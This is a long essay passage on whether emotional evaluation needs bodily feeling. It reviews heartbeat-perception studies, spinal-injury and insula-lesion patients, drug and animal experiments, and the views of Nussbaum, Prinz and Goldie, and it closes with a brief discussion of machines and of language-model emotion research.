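The actual rate at the lowest setting was above 50 because a pacemaker cannot slow a heart that beats faster on its own. The patients' hearts sped up by 48 beats a minute, but their counts rose by only 7, and most of that increase came from the men counting more at the highest setting. At the two lower settings, the patients counted roughly the same number. Their scores were also almost identical, which could be mistaken for consistent skill, because the formula treats counting too many and counting too few as the same error. The patients were about 70 years old on average, but healthy younger people scored no better.

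Healthy people also admit to guessing. In *The Heartbeat Counting Task Largely Involves non-Interoceptive Processes*, Desmedt, Luminet and Corneille (2018) studied 123 students and found that 91.8% said they had estimated their heart rate at least some of the time. When the researchers told the students to report only the beats they felt, the average score fell from 0.61 to 0.30. Caution may explain some of that fall, since students told not to guess may also leave out faint beats they did feel. But the students who said they relied most on estimation also lost the most points, which suggests that much of the original score came from guesswork.

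In *Interoceptive accuracy scores from the heartbeat counting task are problematic*, Zamariola, Maurage and colleagues (2018) combined data from 572 students. The correlation between recorded and counted heartbeats was only 0.16. More than 95% of the students counted too few, so the score mainly measured how many beats a person was willing to report. Students with slower hearts also tended to score higher.

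Defenders of the test disputed this analysis. Ainley, Tsakiris and Pollatos (2020), in *Comment on "Zamariola et al., (2018), Interoceptive Accuracy Scores are Problematic"*, called its reasoning misconceived. *Are interoceptive accuracy scores from the heartbeat counting task problematic?* (2020), a reanalysis of the same data, argued more specifically that simple correlations can be misleading because the score is a ratio. A group can show a low correlation even if some people in it sense every beat while others miss most of theirs. This objection does not apply to the pacemaker experiment or to the drop in scores under stricter instructions, because both results came from comparing people with themselves.

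### Heartbeat perception after spinal injury

In 1994 Montoya and Schandry tested heartbeat perception in people with spinal cord injuries and in healthy people, and asked both groups about their emotions. The injured people perceived their heartbeats less accurately and reported less intense emotions. The peripheral feedback hypothesis predicts this result, which concerns the intensity of emotions rather than evaluation.

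The injury could have affected perception and emotion separately, so the result does not show that the poorer perception caused the weaker emotions. Comparing patients with lesions at the same level would provide better evidence. If those who sensed their hearts least also reported the weakest emotions, the injury itself could not explain the difference.

Heartbeat-counting scores are a particularly poor way to compare patients with healthy people. A man with a neck injury may still base his count on what he knew about his pulse before the injury, and his heart rate may since have changed. His score could rise or fall even if his ability to sense his heart stayed the same. For these reasons the study deserves less weight than it has received, though it remains an exception to the later laboratory work, in which patients reported emotions as intense as anyone else's.

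### Arousal, valence and the words people choose

Studies of healthy people can relate differences in heartbeat perception to emotion without an injury complicating the comparison. Barrett, Quigley and colleagues (2004), in *Interoceptive Sensitivity and Self-Reports of Emotional Experience*, noted that the early results conflicted. In one experiment, people who were good at detecting their heartbeats reported stronger emotions during films. In another, good detectors moved their faces more while looking at emotional slides but did not report feeling more. Barrett's team thought that people who sense their hearts well might pay more attention to how activated they feel, rather than feel more intensely.

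To test this, Feldman Barrett's team asked 55 students to rate their current feelings on a long list of adjectives three times a day for 60 days. "Nervous" and "sad" both describe unpleasant states, but a nervous person is activated and a sad person is not. A student who gives the two words similar ratings on every occasion is therefore mainly reporting displeasure, while one who rates them differently is also reporting his level of activation.

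The researchers paired 16 of the adjectives in all 120 possible ways and calculated how closely each student's ratings of the two words in a pair rose and fell together. They then compared these correlations with how much the words differ in the arousal they imply. The better the match, the more weight the student gave to arousal, which they called arousal focus. They measured valence focus, the weight given to pleasantness, in the same way.

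The students also did a heartbeat detection task. On each of 100 trials, they heard ten tones, which followed the electrical signal of each heartbeat by either 200 or 500 milliseconds, and said whether the tones coincided with their heartbeats. Knowing one's usual pulse does not help, because the tones come at the same rate with both delays.

Students who were better at detecting their heartbeats had higher arousal focus, but the correlation was 0.23, so heartbeat detection accounted for about 5% of the variance in arousal focus. The correlation was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which the researchers justified by having predicted the direction. A two-tailed test would have given a probability of about 0.09. The researchers found a link again in a second study.

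The researchers had expected no link between heartbeat detection and valence focus, and in the first study they found no positive one. Students who detected their heartbeats better did not give more weight to whether a state was pleasant or unpleasant, and their emotions were not more intense. The students who reported the most intense emotions were somewhat worse at detecting their heartbeats, the opposite of what the peripheral feedback hypothesis would suggest.

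If people learn what is good or bad for them from bodily feeling, one might expect those who sense their bodies well to be clearer about valence. This result is weak evidence against that. With 55 students, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.37 or larger. Also, valence focus measures how people use words for their own states, and a person can ignore fine differences in pleasantness while still seeing that a dog is dangerous.

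Later studies have found similar but inconsistent results. In one experiment, people who tracked their heartbeats well showed a closer link between changes in their heart rate and how aroused they said emotional pictures made them, but not between those changes and how pleasant they found the pictures. Ferentzi, Vig and colleagues (2021), in *Mental heartbeat tracking and rating of emotional pictures are not related*, found no relationship between heartbeat counting and picture ratings. Suzuki and Yamamoto (2023), in *The influence of interoceptive accuracy on the verbalization of emotions*, found that people who perceived their heartbeats more accurately had higher arousal focus when rating their own positive emotions, but not when describing emotions in their own words.

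### Where the heartbeat tests stand now

The detection task avoids the guessing problem but assumes that everybody feels a heartbeat at about the same moment, roughly 200 milliseconds after the electrical signal. Adams, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Differences in Heartbeat‐Tone Synchronicity Judgments*, checked this with a newer test in which people turn a dial until a series of tones seems to match their heartbeats. They examined 43 people who consistently chose the same delay, and so evidently could feel their hearts. Between 53.5% and 97.7% of them, depending on how precisely people can judge such timing, felt the beat at a moment that matched neither of the delays in the usual detection task.

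Someone who feels his heartbeat 350 milliseconds after the electrical signal has no reason to prefer tones at 200 milliseconds to tones at 500. He will answer at random and appear not to feel his heartbeat. This may have happened with some of the students in the 2004 study. Such errors usually weaken a correlation, so the true correlation between heartbeat detection and arousal focus could be higher than 0.23.

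If the counting and detection tasks measure the same ability, their scores should be related. But Ring and Brener (2018) found no relationship, and pooled results from 22 studies show only a small one. Adams and colleagues report that researchers now use the counting task less than they did, though it is still in use. Thomas, Schulz and colleagues (2026), in *Cardiac interoception in chronic pain*, gave both tasks to 76 hospital patients with chronic pain and found that neither score was related to how much pain the patients reported.

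The newer test suggests that few people can feel their heartbeat at rest. Adams and colleagues pooled results from 381 people, of whom only 55 (14%) could do so reliably. Older tests gave figures between a third and just over half. Even if the higher figures are right, many people with ordinary emotional lives cannot detect their resting heartbeat.

This would not have troubled James, since a frightened person's heart beats much harder than a resting person's. It is a bigger problem for studies that use resting tests to estimate how much bodily feeling a person has during an emotion. At a rate of 14%, only about three people in a group of 20 healthy controls would sense their heartbeats, so a group of patients could not score much lower.

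### What the brain does after each heartbeat

Researchers can avoid relying on people's reports by recording the brain's response to the heart. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records electrical activity at the scalp, but the response to one heartbeat cannot be distinguished from the brain's other activity. Researchers therefore cut the recording into short segments that each begin at a heartbeat and average many of them. Activity unrelated to the heart tends to cancel out, leaving the heartbeat-evoked potential.

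In *I sync, therefore I am*, Young, Ericson and Schooler (2026) describe the brain's electrical response to a heartbeat as usually appearing 200 to 600 milliseconds after the heart's electrical signal. The response tends to be larger when people are aroused, attending to their hearts or doing tasks that call for empathy. The heart's electrical field also reaches the scalp, so researchers have to remove it before they can attribute the remaining signal to the brain.

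This measure would suit patients with spinal injuries because nobody can raise it by guessing, but its results are not yet dependable. In *Heartbeat-evoked potentials reveal interoceptive dysfunction in clinical disorders*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 80 studies and found conflicting results for depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. Thomas and colleagues found no difference in the chronic pain patients' responses between counting heartbeats and resting, although attention to the heart is supposed to enlarge the response.

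Even a reliable measure would show only that a signal had reached the cortex. The person may not feel the signal, and its size does not show whether he sees anything as good or bad.

### Blocking bodily arousal with drugs

Researchers can use drugs to test whether bodily signals change emotion, which correlations cannot show. Beta-blockers such as propranolol block the receptors through which adrenaline and noradrenaline speed up the heart. Researchers can randomly assign volunteers to take either the drug, which removes part of the bodily response, or a placebo.

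Many early experiments found that beta-blockers made little difference to healthy people's emotions. Reisenzein reviewed the evidence in 1983 and concluded that it supported, at most, the claim that feedback from bodily arousal can intensify an emotion.

Anxious patients may differ in how they respond to propranolol. In 1974 Tyrer and Lader treated 12 chronically anxious people with propranolol, the tranquilliser diazepam and a placebo. Propranolol worked better than the placebo only for those whose anxiety was mainly bodily. This result fits Tyrer's findings with healthy volunteers and again concerns intensity, but it is tentative because the study had only 12 patients.

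A larger experiment measured feeling and appraisal separately. In 2021 MacCormack and colleagues gave 90 healthy young adults either 40 milligrams of propranolol or a placebo. The volunteers then gave an impromptu speech and did difficult arithmetic in front of judges. The propranolol group showed weaker sympathetic responses and reported less of the activated, unpleasant emotions, such as anxiety, than the placebo group. The two groups' appraisals of the situation did not reliably differ.

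We would expect this result if bodily arousal strengthens the feeling of anxiety but people work out what a situation means for them in some other way. It is consistent with Bermond's claim that bodily sensations and evaluations can change independently, and has the advantage of not relying on people's memories of how they felt before an injury. A defender of the constitutive hypothesis can still reply that the appraisals were considered judgements on a questionnaire. The volunteers on propranolol may have found the speech less threatening even though they knew, like the others, that it mattered. Propranolol also leaves breathing, muscle tension and sweating largely intact, so the volunteers lost far less of their bodily response than a patient with PAF.

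Propranolol also enters the brain, so it may act there as well as on the heart. In a 1994 memory study, Cahill and colleagues found that people who had taken propranolol before seeing an upsetting story reacted to it as emotionally as others but remembered less of it a week later. In 1998 van Stegeren and colleagues compared propranolol with nadolol, which also slows the heart but hardly enters the brain. Only propranolol impaired memory, which suggests that the impairment came from its effects in the brain. The same comparison during a stressful speech would show whether the weaker anxiety came from the drug's effects on the heart or in the brain.

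### Speeding up a mouse's heart

The reverse experiment is to make the heart race and see whether fear follows. Marañón had tried this with adrenaline, which spreads through the whole body. In 2023 Hsueh and colleagues at Stanford University stimulated only the heart. They used a virus to make the heart muscle of mice sensitive to light, then fitted the animals with a small vest that flashed red light through the skin. Each flash triggered a beat. Short bursts of flashes raised the heart rate to 900 beats a minute, above the normal 600 to 700.

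The mice became more cautious, but only in risky situations. On a raised maze, they spent less time on the open arms, where a mouse is exposed. In another test, thirsty mice could press a lever for water, but some presses brought a shock instead. Pacing the heart made them press less, but only when there was a risk of a shock. The mice did not avoid a chamber in which their hearts had raced.

These are measures of behaviour, so nobody can be sure what the mice felt. They still bear on evaluation, because a racing heart changed how the mice treated a risky place but not a safe one. The faster heartbeat seems to have added to a threat they had already detected, as the adjusting hypothesis predicts, and did not by itself make them treat their surroundings as dangerous. The pacing may instead have been uncomfortable and put the mice off taking risks, but their willingness to stay in the chamber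 where it happened counts against this.

The researchers also found that pacing activated the posterior insula, a part of the brain that registers the state of the body. When they silenced this area, pacing no longer made the mice more cautious. The effect therefore depended on the posterior insula and not just on the heart's pumping.

A milder version of this experiment happens naturally in people. Each time the heart contracts, pressure sensors in the arteries send signals to the brain, then stop until the next beat. Researchers can time a picture to appear in either phase. Young and colleagues report that during a contraction, people tend to notice neutral sights, sounds and touches less, but they rate emotional stimuli as more intense and pay more attention to them. The effect on attention is closer to evaluation than the effect on rated intensity is. The pressure signals travel through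 nerves in the neck, including the vagus, so they should survive a spinal injury. If the timing effect were as strong in people with spinal cord injuries in the neck as in other people, that would help explain why their emotional responses to pictures are so often normal.

### Breathing and the length of a fright

A bodily signal might also affect how long an emotion lasts without affecting whether it starts. In *Breathing-driven prefrontal oscillations regulate maintenance of conditioned-fear evoked freezing independently of initiation*, Bagur, Lefort and colleagues (2021) tested this in mice that had learned to expect a shock after a certain sound. When the mice hear the sound, they freeze, and their breathing settles into a steady rhythm of about four breaths a second. Air moving through the nose stimulates the olfactory bulb, the brain's first relay for smell, which passes the rhythm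 on to the prefrontal cortex.

Bagur's team interrupted this route in some mice by removing the olfactory bulbs before training, and in others by using light to drive cells in the bulb at a competing rhythm while the sound was playing. Both groups froze less than control mice. The second method is more informative because these mice had learned about the sound with their brains working normally.

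An animal could freeze less because it starts less often or because it stops sooner. To separate these, the researchers treated a mouse as being in one of two states, frozen or active, with a fixed chance of staying in that state from one moment to the next. If the chance of staying frozen is *p*, the average length of a freeze is

1 ÷ (1 − *p*)

moments. For example, lowering *p* from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the average freeze from ten moments to five, even if the mouse is just as likely to start freezing as before.

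Mice subjected to the interference began to freeze as readily as other mice but stopped sooner. Among those given the competing rhythm, no freeze lasted longer than 30 seconds. These mice also froze more often, as one would expect if they kept stopping early and starting again.

The result concerns how long the mice froze. They evidently still recognised the sound as a threat, since they started to freeze when they heard it. Without the rhythm from their breathing, either the threat stopped affecting them sooner or they found it harder to keep still. An earlier team had reported the opposite, that mice froze more after a drug destroyed the lining of the nose. Bagur and colleagues repeated that experiment and saw a similar trend, but they thought it was hard to interpret because the drug also made the mice lose weight and disturbed their sleep.

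Hohmann's patient H.G. described something similar when he said that his fright after the burst tyre ended as soon as he was safe. But his lumbar injury did not affect the nerves in his nose, so the breathing route does not explain his shorter fear. The mouse experiment still shows that researchers who measure only the peak of an emotion could miss an effect of bodily signals.

### People without an insula

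The insula appears in nearly all these accounts, as it did in Damasio's theory and the PAF scans. If people need the insula for bodily feeling, and bodily feeling for emotion, someone who has lost the insula on both sides of the brain should have very little emotion.

A few people have damage to the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex on both sides of the brain, usually from encephalitis caused by the herpes virus. In 2009 Khalsa and colleagues studied one such man. They injected him with isoproterenol, which makes the heart beat faster and harder, and asked him to turn a dial to show how strongly he felt his heartbeat. He reported the change much as healthy people did. The researchers then numbed the skin of the chest where each person felt the beat most strongly. The healthy people could still feel their hearts race, but the patient could not.

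So people can sense their hearts by at least two routes. One runs through the skin, which the heart beats against from inside, and the other depends on a network that includes the insula and the cingulate cortex. The patient had only the skin route. Someone with a complete neck injury is in roughly the reverse position, because he has lost sensation from most of his chest but kept the vagus nerve and insula. This could explain why Montoya and Schandry's patients were worse at sensing their heartbeats. Neither kind of patient has lost all feeling of the heart. The researchers studied bodily feeling and did not test whether the patient evaluated threats normally.

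In 2013, Damasio and colleagues described a similar patient. Encephalitis had destroyed both of his insulae, yet he still reported pain, pleasure, hunger and emotions such as happiness and sadness, and he behaved accordingly. The researchers concluded that the insula is not essential for feeling. They proposed that feelings begin in the brainstem, where signals from the body first arrive, and that the cortex connects them to planning, memory and imagination.

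This case is strong evidence against the idea that all felt emotion depends on the insula, but weaker evidence about how intense the man's emotions were. James wanted such patients to compare their feelings with their earlier ones. The infection had also damaged this man's memory, so he could not do this reliably, and a moderate loss of intensity could have gone unnoticed.

It is also compatible with the finding by Hsueh's team that briefly silencing the insula in mice removed the extra caution that a racing heart produced. The patient had lived without his insula for years, and other parts of his brain may have taken over some of its functions in that time. Or the insula may let the state of the body strengthen or weaken an emotion that other areas can produce without it. Researchers could test this by making such a patient's heart race while he looked at something threatening, and checking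 whether he found it more threatening.

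## 2001 to 2026: What the cases show about evaluation without feeling

Philosophers have drawn opposite conclusions from these patients, partly because they disagree about what makes an evaluation emotional. Martha Nussbaum thinks emotion is a kind of judgement, Jesse Prinz thinks it is a perception of the body, and Peter Goldie thinks some emotional feeling is directed at the world. If a patient knows he is in danger but no longer feels his heart race, they could disagree about whether he has lost anything essential to fear.

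### Nussbaum: judging that something matters

Nussbaum (2001), in *Upheavals of Thought*, revives the Stoic view that emotions are judgements of value. A woman who grieves for her mother judges that someone central to her own life is gone. For Nussbaum, this judgement is the grief itself and needs nothing bodily to complete it. The judgement must concern the woman's own flourishing, so a stranger can agree, without grieving, that her mother was a fine person and has died.

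Nussbaum tests whether a bodily change belongs in the definition of grief by asking whether we would still call a state grief if we learned that the change was missing. She thinks we would. If her pulse had never risen above sixty while she mourned her mother, she says, she would still have been grieving. She adds in a parenthesis that people with quadriplegia lack the usual connections between the brain's control of circulation and the organs that respond to it, yet "we have no difficulty thinking that such people really have emotions".

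This overstates the loss, because the vagus still connects the brain to the heart after a neck injury. It also relies on how other people would describe the patients, whereas James wanted the patients' own accounts. Some of Hohmann's men were more doubtful than Nussbaum. C.N. said he had not felt afraid of the dropped cigarette, and W.E. doubted that he really felt what he called fear.

Nussbaum can answer this because she distinguishes two kinds of feeling. Some, such as trembling, boiling and fatigue, have no content and may or may not accompany an emotion. Others, such as the feeling that life is empty without a certain person, have rich content, and she counts them as judgements. She also accepts that emotions can be unconscious. One of her examples, from the philosopher George Pitcher, is a job applicant whose voice turns icy after an interviewer insults him, though he is too intent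 on making a good impression to feel angry. C.N. might similarly have been afraid without feeling it.

Given this answer, the patients' reports don't count against the theory, but they also give it little support. A man who judges that his life is at risk fits the theory whether or not he says he is afraid.

Nussbaum's account of intensity is easier to test. She holds that an emotion is as strong as its object is important to the person, so nobody grieves for a lost toothbrush, and people grieve only mildly for someone who played a small part in their lives. C.N. presumably cared as much as anyone about not burning to death. If his fear had weakened, its strength cannot have depended on importance alone. Nussbaum could reply that he had lost only the trembling, but then she would mean something different by "intensity" from what Hohmann's men were describing.

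### Prinz: perceiving danger through the body

In *Gut Reactions*, Prinz (2004) distinguishes what a state registers from what it represents. An emotion registers the bodily changes that cause it, but it represents whatever evolution or learning has given it the function of detecting. It can represent something without having parts that describe it, just as a radar detector's beep represents police radar although no part of the beep stands for "police" or "radar".

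Prinz explains sadness similarly. A divorce, a rejection letter and a mislaid pair of favourite sunglasses have little in common except that the person has lost something he values. Each produces bodily changes, which the brain registers, and the resulting state represents a loss. Prinz argues that detecting loss must be the state's function, because knowing that one's blood vessels have narrowed is not much use in itself. On his account, the person does not also have to judge that he has lost something.

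A patient who evaluated emotionally without perceiving any bodily change, real or simulated, would refute this theory. Prinz thinks the spinal studies have not found such a patient, and he first points out that their results conflict. Chwalisz and colleagues had suggested that the men in Hohmann's study understated their emotions because therapists in the 1960s encouraged stoicism, or because everything seemed dull after the trauma of injury. Prinz replies that Chwalisz's patients may have overstated theirs to avoid stigma, or may have misremembered their earlier emotions, if remembering an emotion requires bodily states they could no longer enter. These are only possibilities, and they do not favour either study.

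Prinz's more important reply is that spinal patients keep their facial expressions and brain chemistry, and that Damasio's as-if loop can simulate the missing bodily changes, much as people can picture an apple that isn't there. A review of *Gut Reactions* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found "no compelling evidence" for Prinz's theory, but also no clear evidence against the James–Lange theory it builds on.

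Rolls's objection to somatic markers also applies to the appeal to simulation, because the brain has to pick out the threat before it can simulate a reaction to it. Prinz can answer that detecting a trigger is different from evaluating it, since the sight of a snake might set off the reaction without representing danger. The patients' evaluations would then depend on the simulation. Nicotra and colleagues found in their scans that the face that predicted a shock activated the front of the insula in spinal patients, as a simulation might. This is only weak evidence of simulation, because the insula has other functions.

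Prinz also suggests in a footnote that intense fear may represent a more serious danger than mild fear. If so, a patient whose fear has become fainter should take the danger to be smaller. Bermond's separate scores for bodily sensations and evaluations are weak evidence against this, as is the experiment in which propranolol reduced anxiety without reliably changing appraisals. Both Nussbaum and Prinz expect the strength of an emotion to match what the person thinks is at stake, so someone who feels less but sees the same danger poses a difficulty for both.

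### Goldie and Cochrane: feelings about the world

Goldie (2002), in *Emotions, feelings and intentionality*, adds to his account of "feelings towards". He argues that bodily feelings have an object too, the condition of the body, and can reveal that something dangerous is nearby. A feeling towards the dangerous thing involves a special way of thinking about it, which Goldie compares to Frank Jackson's thought experiment about a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has only seen black and white. When she first sees red, she seems to learn something new. Similarly, someone might know exactly why ice is dangerous and still come to think of the danger in a new way the first time she is afraid of slipping.

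In his 2000 book *The Emotions*, Goldie describes a driver who swerves to avoid an oncoming car. The driver notices his cold sweat, white knuckles and pounding heart only after he stops. He agrees that he was afraid while swerving, although he did not feel fear at the time. In *The Double Intentionality of Emotional Experience* (2017), Cochrane supposes that the driver can never feel his body's responses, though his brain still uses them to guide his actions. Cochrane thinks this driver would still be afraid, because he would experience the oncoming car as dangerous. In other frightening situations, time may seem to slow down or a weapon may take up a person's whole attention, and neither experience is a feeling of the body.

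The imaginary driver's body responds normally, whereas people with PAF have lost many of their bodily responses. This matters because Cochrane allows that such responses may be necessary for emotion even when nobody feels them. If people with PAF still evaluate emotionally, then a racing heart is unnecessary, whether or not the person feels it. The driver's case couldn't show this because his body still responds. However, people with PAF can still tense their muscles and get out of the way, and Cochrane could say that these responses are enough.

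Goldie's second kind of feeling is controversial. *Goldie's Puzzling Two Feelings* (2009) questions whether there are two distinct kinds. Mitchell, in *The Irreducibility of Emotional Phenomenology*, argues that typical emotional experiences consist of feelings towards value, which cannot be explained as a mixture of other kinds of experience. Patients could help to settle this. If a dog's menacing look is a bodily feeling that people mistake for something about the dog, the look should fade as bodily feeling does. It would therefore be more informative to ask patients whether threats still look menacing, or whether time still seems to slow down, than to ask only how afraid they feel.

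Cochrane thinks bodily feelings have a meaning of their own, because through them a person senses how his body is prepared to deal with its surroundings. Someone who has had a day of small frustrations may come home with a general bodily discomfort that is not about any of them, and lose his temper at the next provocation. On this view, when C.N. became "thinking mad, not shaking mad", he may have lost the sense of being ready to hit someone as well as the heat of his anger. That change in feeling would be accurate, since a man paralysed from the neck down cannot hit anyone.

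Barlassina and Newen (2014), in *The Role of Bodily Perception in Emotion*, also combine perceptions of the body with representations of things outside it, but they hold that an emotion requires both. If a patient perceived nothing in his body and still saw a danger as clearly as ever, they would have to say that he had no emotion. Cochrane would say that he had one with part of its usual content missing. Furtak, in *Emotion, the bodily, and the cognitive*, says that each side of the wider debate has had to qualify its position to accommodate the other. Part of the remaining disagreement is about which states to call "emotions", and no patient can settle that, but whether the danger still matters to the patient is a factual question.

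### The argument from the patients

It takes five premises to get from these patients to the conclusion that emotional evaluation needs no feeling of any kind:

1. In situations that would normally arouse emotion, the patients have no bodily feeling.
2. Their experience has no other emotional felt character either.
3. They still take things to be dangerous, insulting or a loss.
4. In doing so they evaluate emotionally, and do not simply reach a correct verdict.
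5. Whatever an adult can still do after losing feeling, a being that never had any feeling could do too.

A more modest argument leaves out the second and fifth premises and concludes only that people who once had normal bodily feeling can evaluate emotionally without it. The other four premises are more doubtful than the third, which has good support because patients readily described threats and injustices and learned which face came before a shock.

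### How much bodily feeling the patients had left

The first premise is false as it stands. Díaz points out in *Emotions and the body* that neither spinal injury nor PAF ever completely removes feedback from the body. The patients may therefore still have enough bodily feeling for emotional evaluation. Comparing the two groups cannot rule this out, because each might retain enough feeling in a different way.

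Díaz suggests that imagination may be the only way to remove bodily feeling altogether. He put James's thought experiment to people recruited online. In the first study, 189 people imagined a dangerous, offensive or sad situation, then imagined being in it without the bodily feelings James listed. On a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 4 ("definitely yes"), their average answer to whether they would be afraid, angry or sad fell from 3.76 to 3.09. About three-quarters thought they probably or definitely would still have the emotion. If James had been right about what people find when they try this, most should have answered 1.

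In the second study, 73 people recalled a real episode in enough detail to bring some of the emotion back. They then imagined that they felt no changes in their bodies. Their average rating fell from 4.05 to 3.45 on a scale from 0 to 6, and more than nine in ten still gave a rating above zero. Before this step, 11 people had reported feeling the emotion with no bodily changes.

These results count against James's claim that most people's introspection agrees with his, but they are weaker evidence about emotion itself. The participants had normal bodily feeling and were only imagining its complete loss, so they could only guess what fear would be like without it. In the first study, about a third of those who said they would still have the emotion justified this by their evaluation of the situation, for example that it could end badly. That supports Nussbaum's claim about when people call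 a state fear, but it does not show that the state would feel like anything or continue to influence them.

The 11 people who reported emotion without bodily changes are more interesting, but recalling an old fright is usually a mild experience, and they may not have noticed small changes in their bodies.

Díaz also uses his results against the as-if loop. He argues that its defenders assume people report emotion only when they feel their bodies, and that his participants' reports contradict this. But the participants' brains may have been simulating bodily changes, or registering real ones, while they answered. A better test would ask patients who report strong fear whether they have phantom sensations or other bodily feelings during it. If many had neither, the defenders would have to rely on simulations that the patients do not feel. Prinz could accept that, because he allows unconscious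 emotions, but James could not.

### Feeling that does not come from the body

A patient who felt nothing in his body could still find a threat unpleasant or menacing. Patients in several studies rated unpleasant pictures much as other people did, and many said their emotions were as intense as before. Unless they were all mistaken, they still felt emotions. The second premise therefore has very little support, and these cases don't show that evaluation can occur without any feeling.

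C.N.'s cigarette fire comes closest to satisfying the premise, because he said he felt no fear. But he did not say he felt nothing, and a man struggling to put out a fire in his own bed probably did not experience the situation as neutral. Nussbaum thinks any sentient being's waking life probably requires feelings of some kind, although she denies that they are part of its grief or fear. If she is right that waking life requires feelings, no conscious patient could satisfy the premise.

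Unconscious emotion in healthy people may be better evidence of emotional evaluation without feeling. If the job applicant is angry without feeling it, he evaluates the insult emotionally without feeling, at least for a few minutes. But Nussbaum calls unconscious emotions atypical and says they depend on conscious ones. The applicant knows what anger feels like and would probably notice his own after the interview. Like the patients, he is capable of feeling but does without it on one occasion.

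### Correct verdicts and emotional evaluations

The philosophers set different standards for the fourth premise. Nussbaum requires the person to judge that something important to their life is at stake. C.N. met that standard, since he knew he could have burned to death. Cochrane looks for active engagement with the danger rather than a "disinterested recognition" of it, and C.N. met this standard too when he struggled to put the cigarette out. Prinz would want to know whether the areas of C.N.'s brain that register the body were active, which nobody can now find out.

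James would reject both of the first two standards, because he thought a cold judgement can also lead a man to save himself. A defender of the constitutive hypothesis can likewise explain most of what patients do as the result of cold judgement.

| Sign of an emotional evaluation | Evidence from patients | How a cold judgement might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The threat holds attention | Nicotra and colleagues: visual areas responded strongly to a face that predicted a shock | The patient had decided to watch for that face |
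| The thought keeps returning | C.N. worried a lot | He had real problems and plenty of time to think |
| The person has an urge to act | Bermond and colleagues: patients marked at least as many statements about evaluations and urges after the injury as before | They worked out what someone in that situation would want to do |
| The evaluation persists against the person's own judgement | Little direct evidence | It could not |

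The explanations in the right-hand column are possible, but together they attribute a lot to cold judgement, which would have to direct attention, recur involuntarily and make people want to retaliate or escape. The defender is then close to saying that a judgement can do everything an emotional evaluation does except feel like one. The disagreement would then be about felt character again.

The clearest evidence would be a fear that conflicts with the person's own judgement, because the judgement could not have produced it. Researchers could take people with neck injuries onto a transparent platform like the one over the Grand Canyon. If a man was certain that it would hold his wheelchair but still kept looking down and wanted to leave, his considered judgement would not explain how he was evaluating the drop.

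### Learning to evaluate and continuing to

The fifth premise equates losing a capacity with never having had it, but the two often differ. A composer who goes deaf can still write music, but it doesn't follow that someone born deaf could have learned to write it in the same way. Most of the patients in these studies reached adulthood with normal bodily feeling, and Heims and colleagues used the late onset of PAF to explain why their patients retained social understanding.

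Feeling could have helped these people acquire evaluations in several ways. It might have taught them as children which things are dangerous, after which memory was enough. It might have shaped the brain circuits that still respond to threats. Or it might have given them the idea of danger in the first place, as Jackson's scientist gets a new idea of red when she first sees it. If the first possibility is right, patients should have trouble with new threats but not with old ones. The card games and the conditioning studies gave mixed evidence on this. If the second or third is right, patients should have no trouble with either kind of threat, because feeling had its effect long before the injury. Studies of adult patients therefore cannot test these two possibilities.

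Prinz's theory suggests a different answer, since it holds that a state represents danger because of how it came to exist. An adult's fear could therefore still represent danger after an injury if the state itself remained, because the injury would not change its history. But a state that had nothing to do with the body could also represent danger if evolution or learning produced it to detect danger.

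Prinz almost says this himself. He imagines creatures with mental states that track dangers and losses but not bodily changes. He argues that these states would still help the creatures survive, and that the creatures would pass them on. He uses the example to show that detecting dangers is what makes emotions useful. The example also implies that a mind could represent danger without perceiving bodily changes, though Prinz would presumably not call the result an emotion.

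### Systems that never had feelings

These cases can't show whether an artificial system could evaluate anything, because every patient had a human brain and a history of feeling. At most, they show that such people can continue to evaluate after losing much of their bodily feeling. Any claim about machines needs separate support, and it helps to distinguish a system's classifying something as bad from that thing being bad for the system.

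Even a simple device can classify. A smoke alarm meets Prinz's conditions for representing fire because it responds to fire, exists for that purpose, and can give a false alarm when somebody burns toast. But the fire doesn't matter to the alarm, which would sound the same way in an empty building about to be demolished.

Both Prinz and Nussbaum require more than this for emotion. Prinz defines a loss as the elimination of something a creature values. If a man's pet turtle dies, he has suffered a loss even before he finds out, but only because he valued the turtle. A program could detect the turtle's death and label it a loss for the man, but it would have to value something to represent a loss of its own. Nussbaum similarly ties emotion to a being's own flourishing and goals.

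She does not think that such a being must have a body. Religious traditions have often ascribed emotions to a bodiless god, and she argues that this makes sense because we can imagine a thinking being, made of matter or not, that cares deeply about something. She says that readers who dislike the argument can ignore it. Even if the argument works, it shows only that the idea of a bodiless being with emotions is not contradictory. It assumes that the being cares and gives no way to tell whether a particular machine cares about anything.

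Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines*, propose building robots from soft, easily damaged materials, with sensors that track their condition. Living things have to keep their temperature, chemistry and energy within narrow limits to survive, and these robots would similarly have to protect themselves to keep working. The robots could then assess events by their effect on their own survival, and Man and Damasio think they might come to have something like feelings.

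This would at least explain how a fire could be bad for the robot. It also suggests why the patients are a poor model for machines. A man with a broken neck has lost many of the signals from his body, but he has just as much at stake as before, because he still has to breathe and eat, and he can still die. It is less clear that self-regulation is sufficient. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery runs low, and few people would say that it minds running out of power. Man and Damasio would need to explain what a more vulnerable robot adds besides more sensors and more ways to break.

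In *Moral Zombies*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz (2021) argues that sentience is necessary for moral agency. In her view, an algorithm that cannot experience pain or pleasure does not understand what it means to hurt someone, so it cannot be morally responsible for doing so. Such an algorithm could still classify cruel acts correctly and refuse to help with them. Someone could object that understanding another's pain might not require having felt any. The patients offer little support for this objection, because they had all felt pain, and people with PAF still can. Their cases are evidence only against the much narrower claim that moral understanding requires normal bodily responses at the time.

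The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism*, doubts that computation alone can produce consciousness. He thinks consciousness probably depends on features of living things, including the way they maintain themselves, so current kinds of AI are unlikely to be conscious, however intelligent they become. If they are not conscious, they feel nothing, and whether they could still evaluate depends on whether evaluation requires feeling. The patients' cases don't settle this, because the patients kept so much of their feeling.

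Research on language models, which learn to predict and write text, has made the question more concrete. In the 2026 paper *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported finding internal representations of emotion concepts in one of the company's models. When they strengthened or weakened some of these representations, the model's behaviour changed. The researchers did not claim that the model felt anything.

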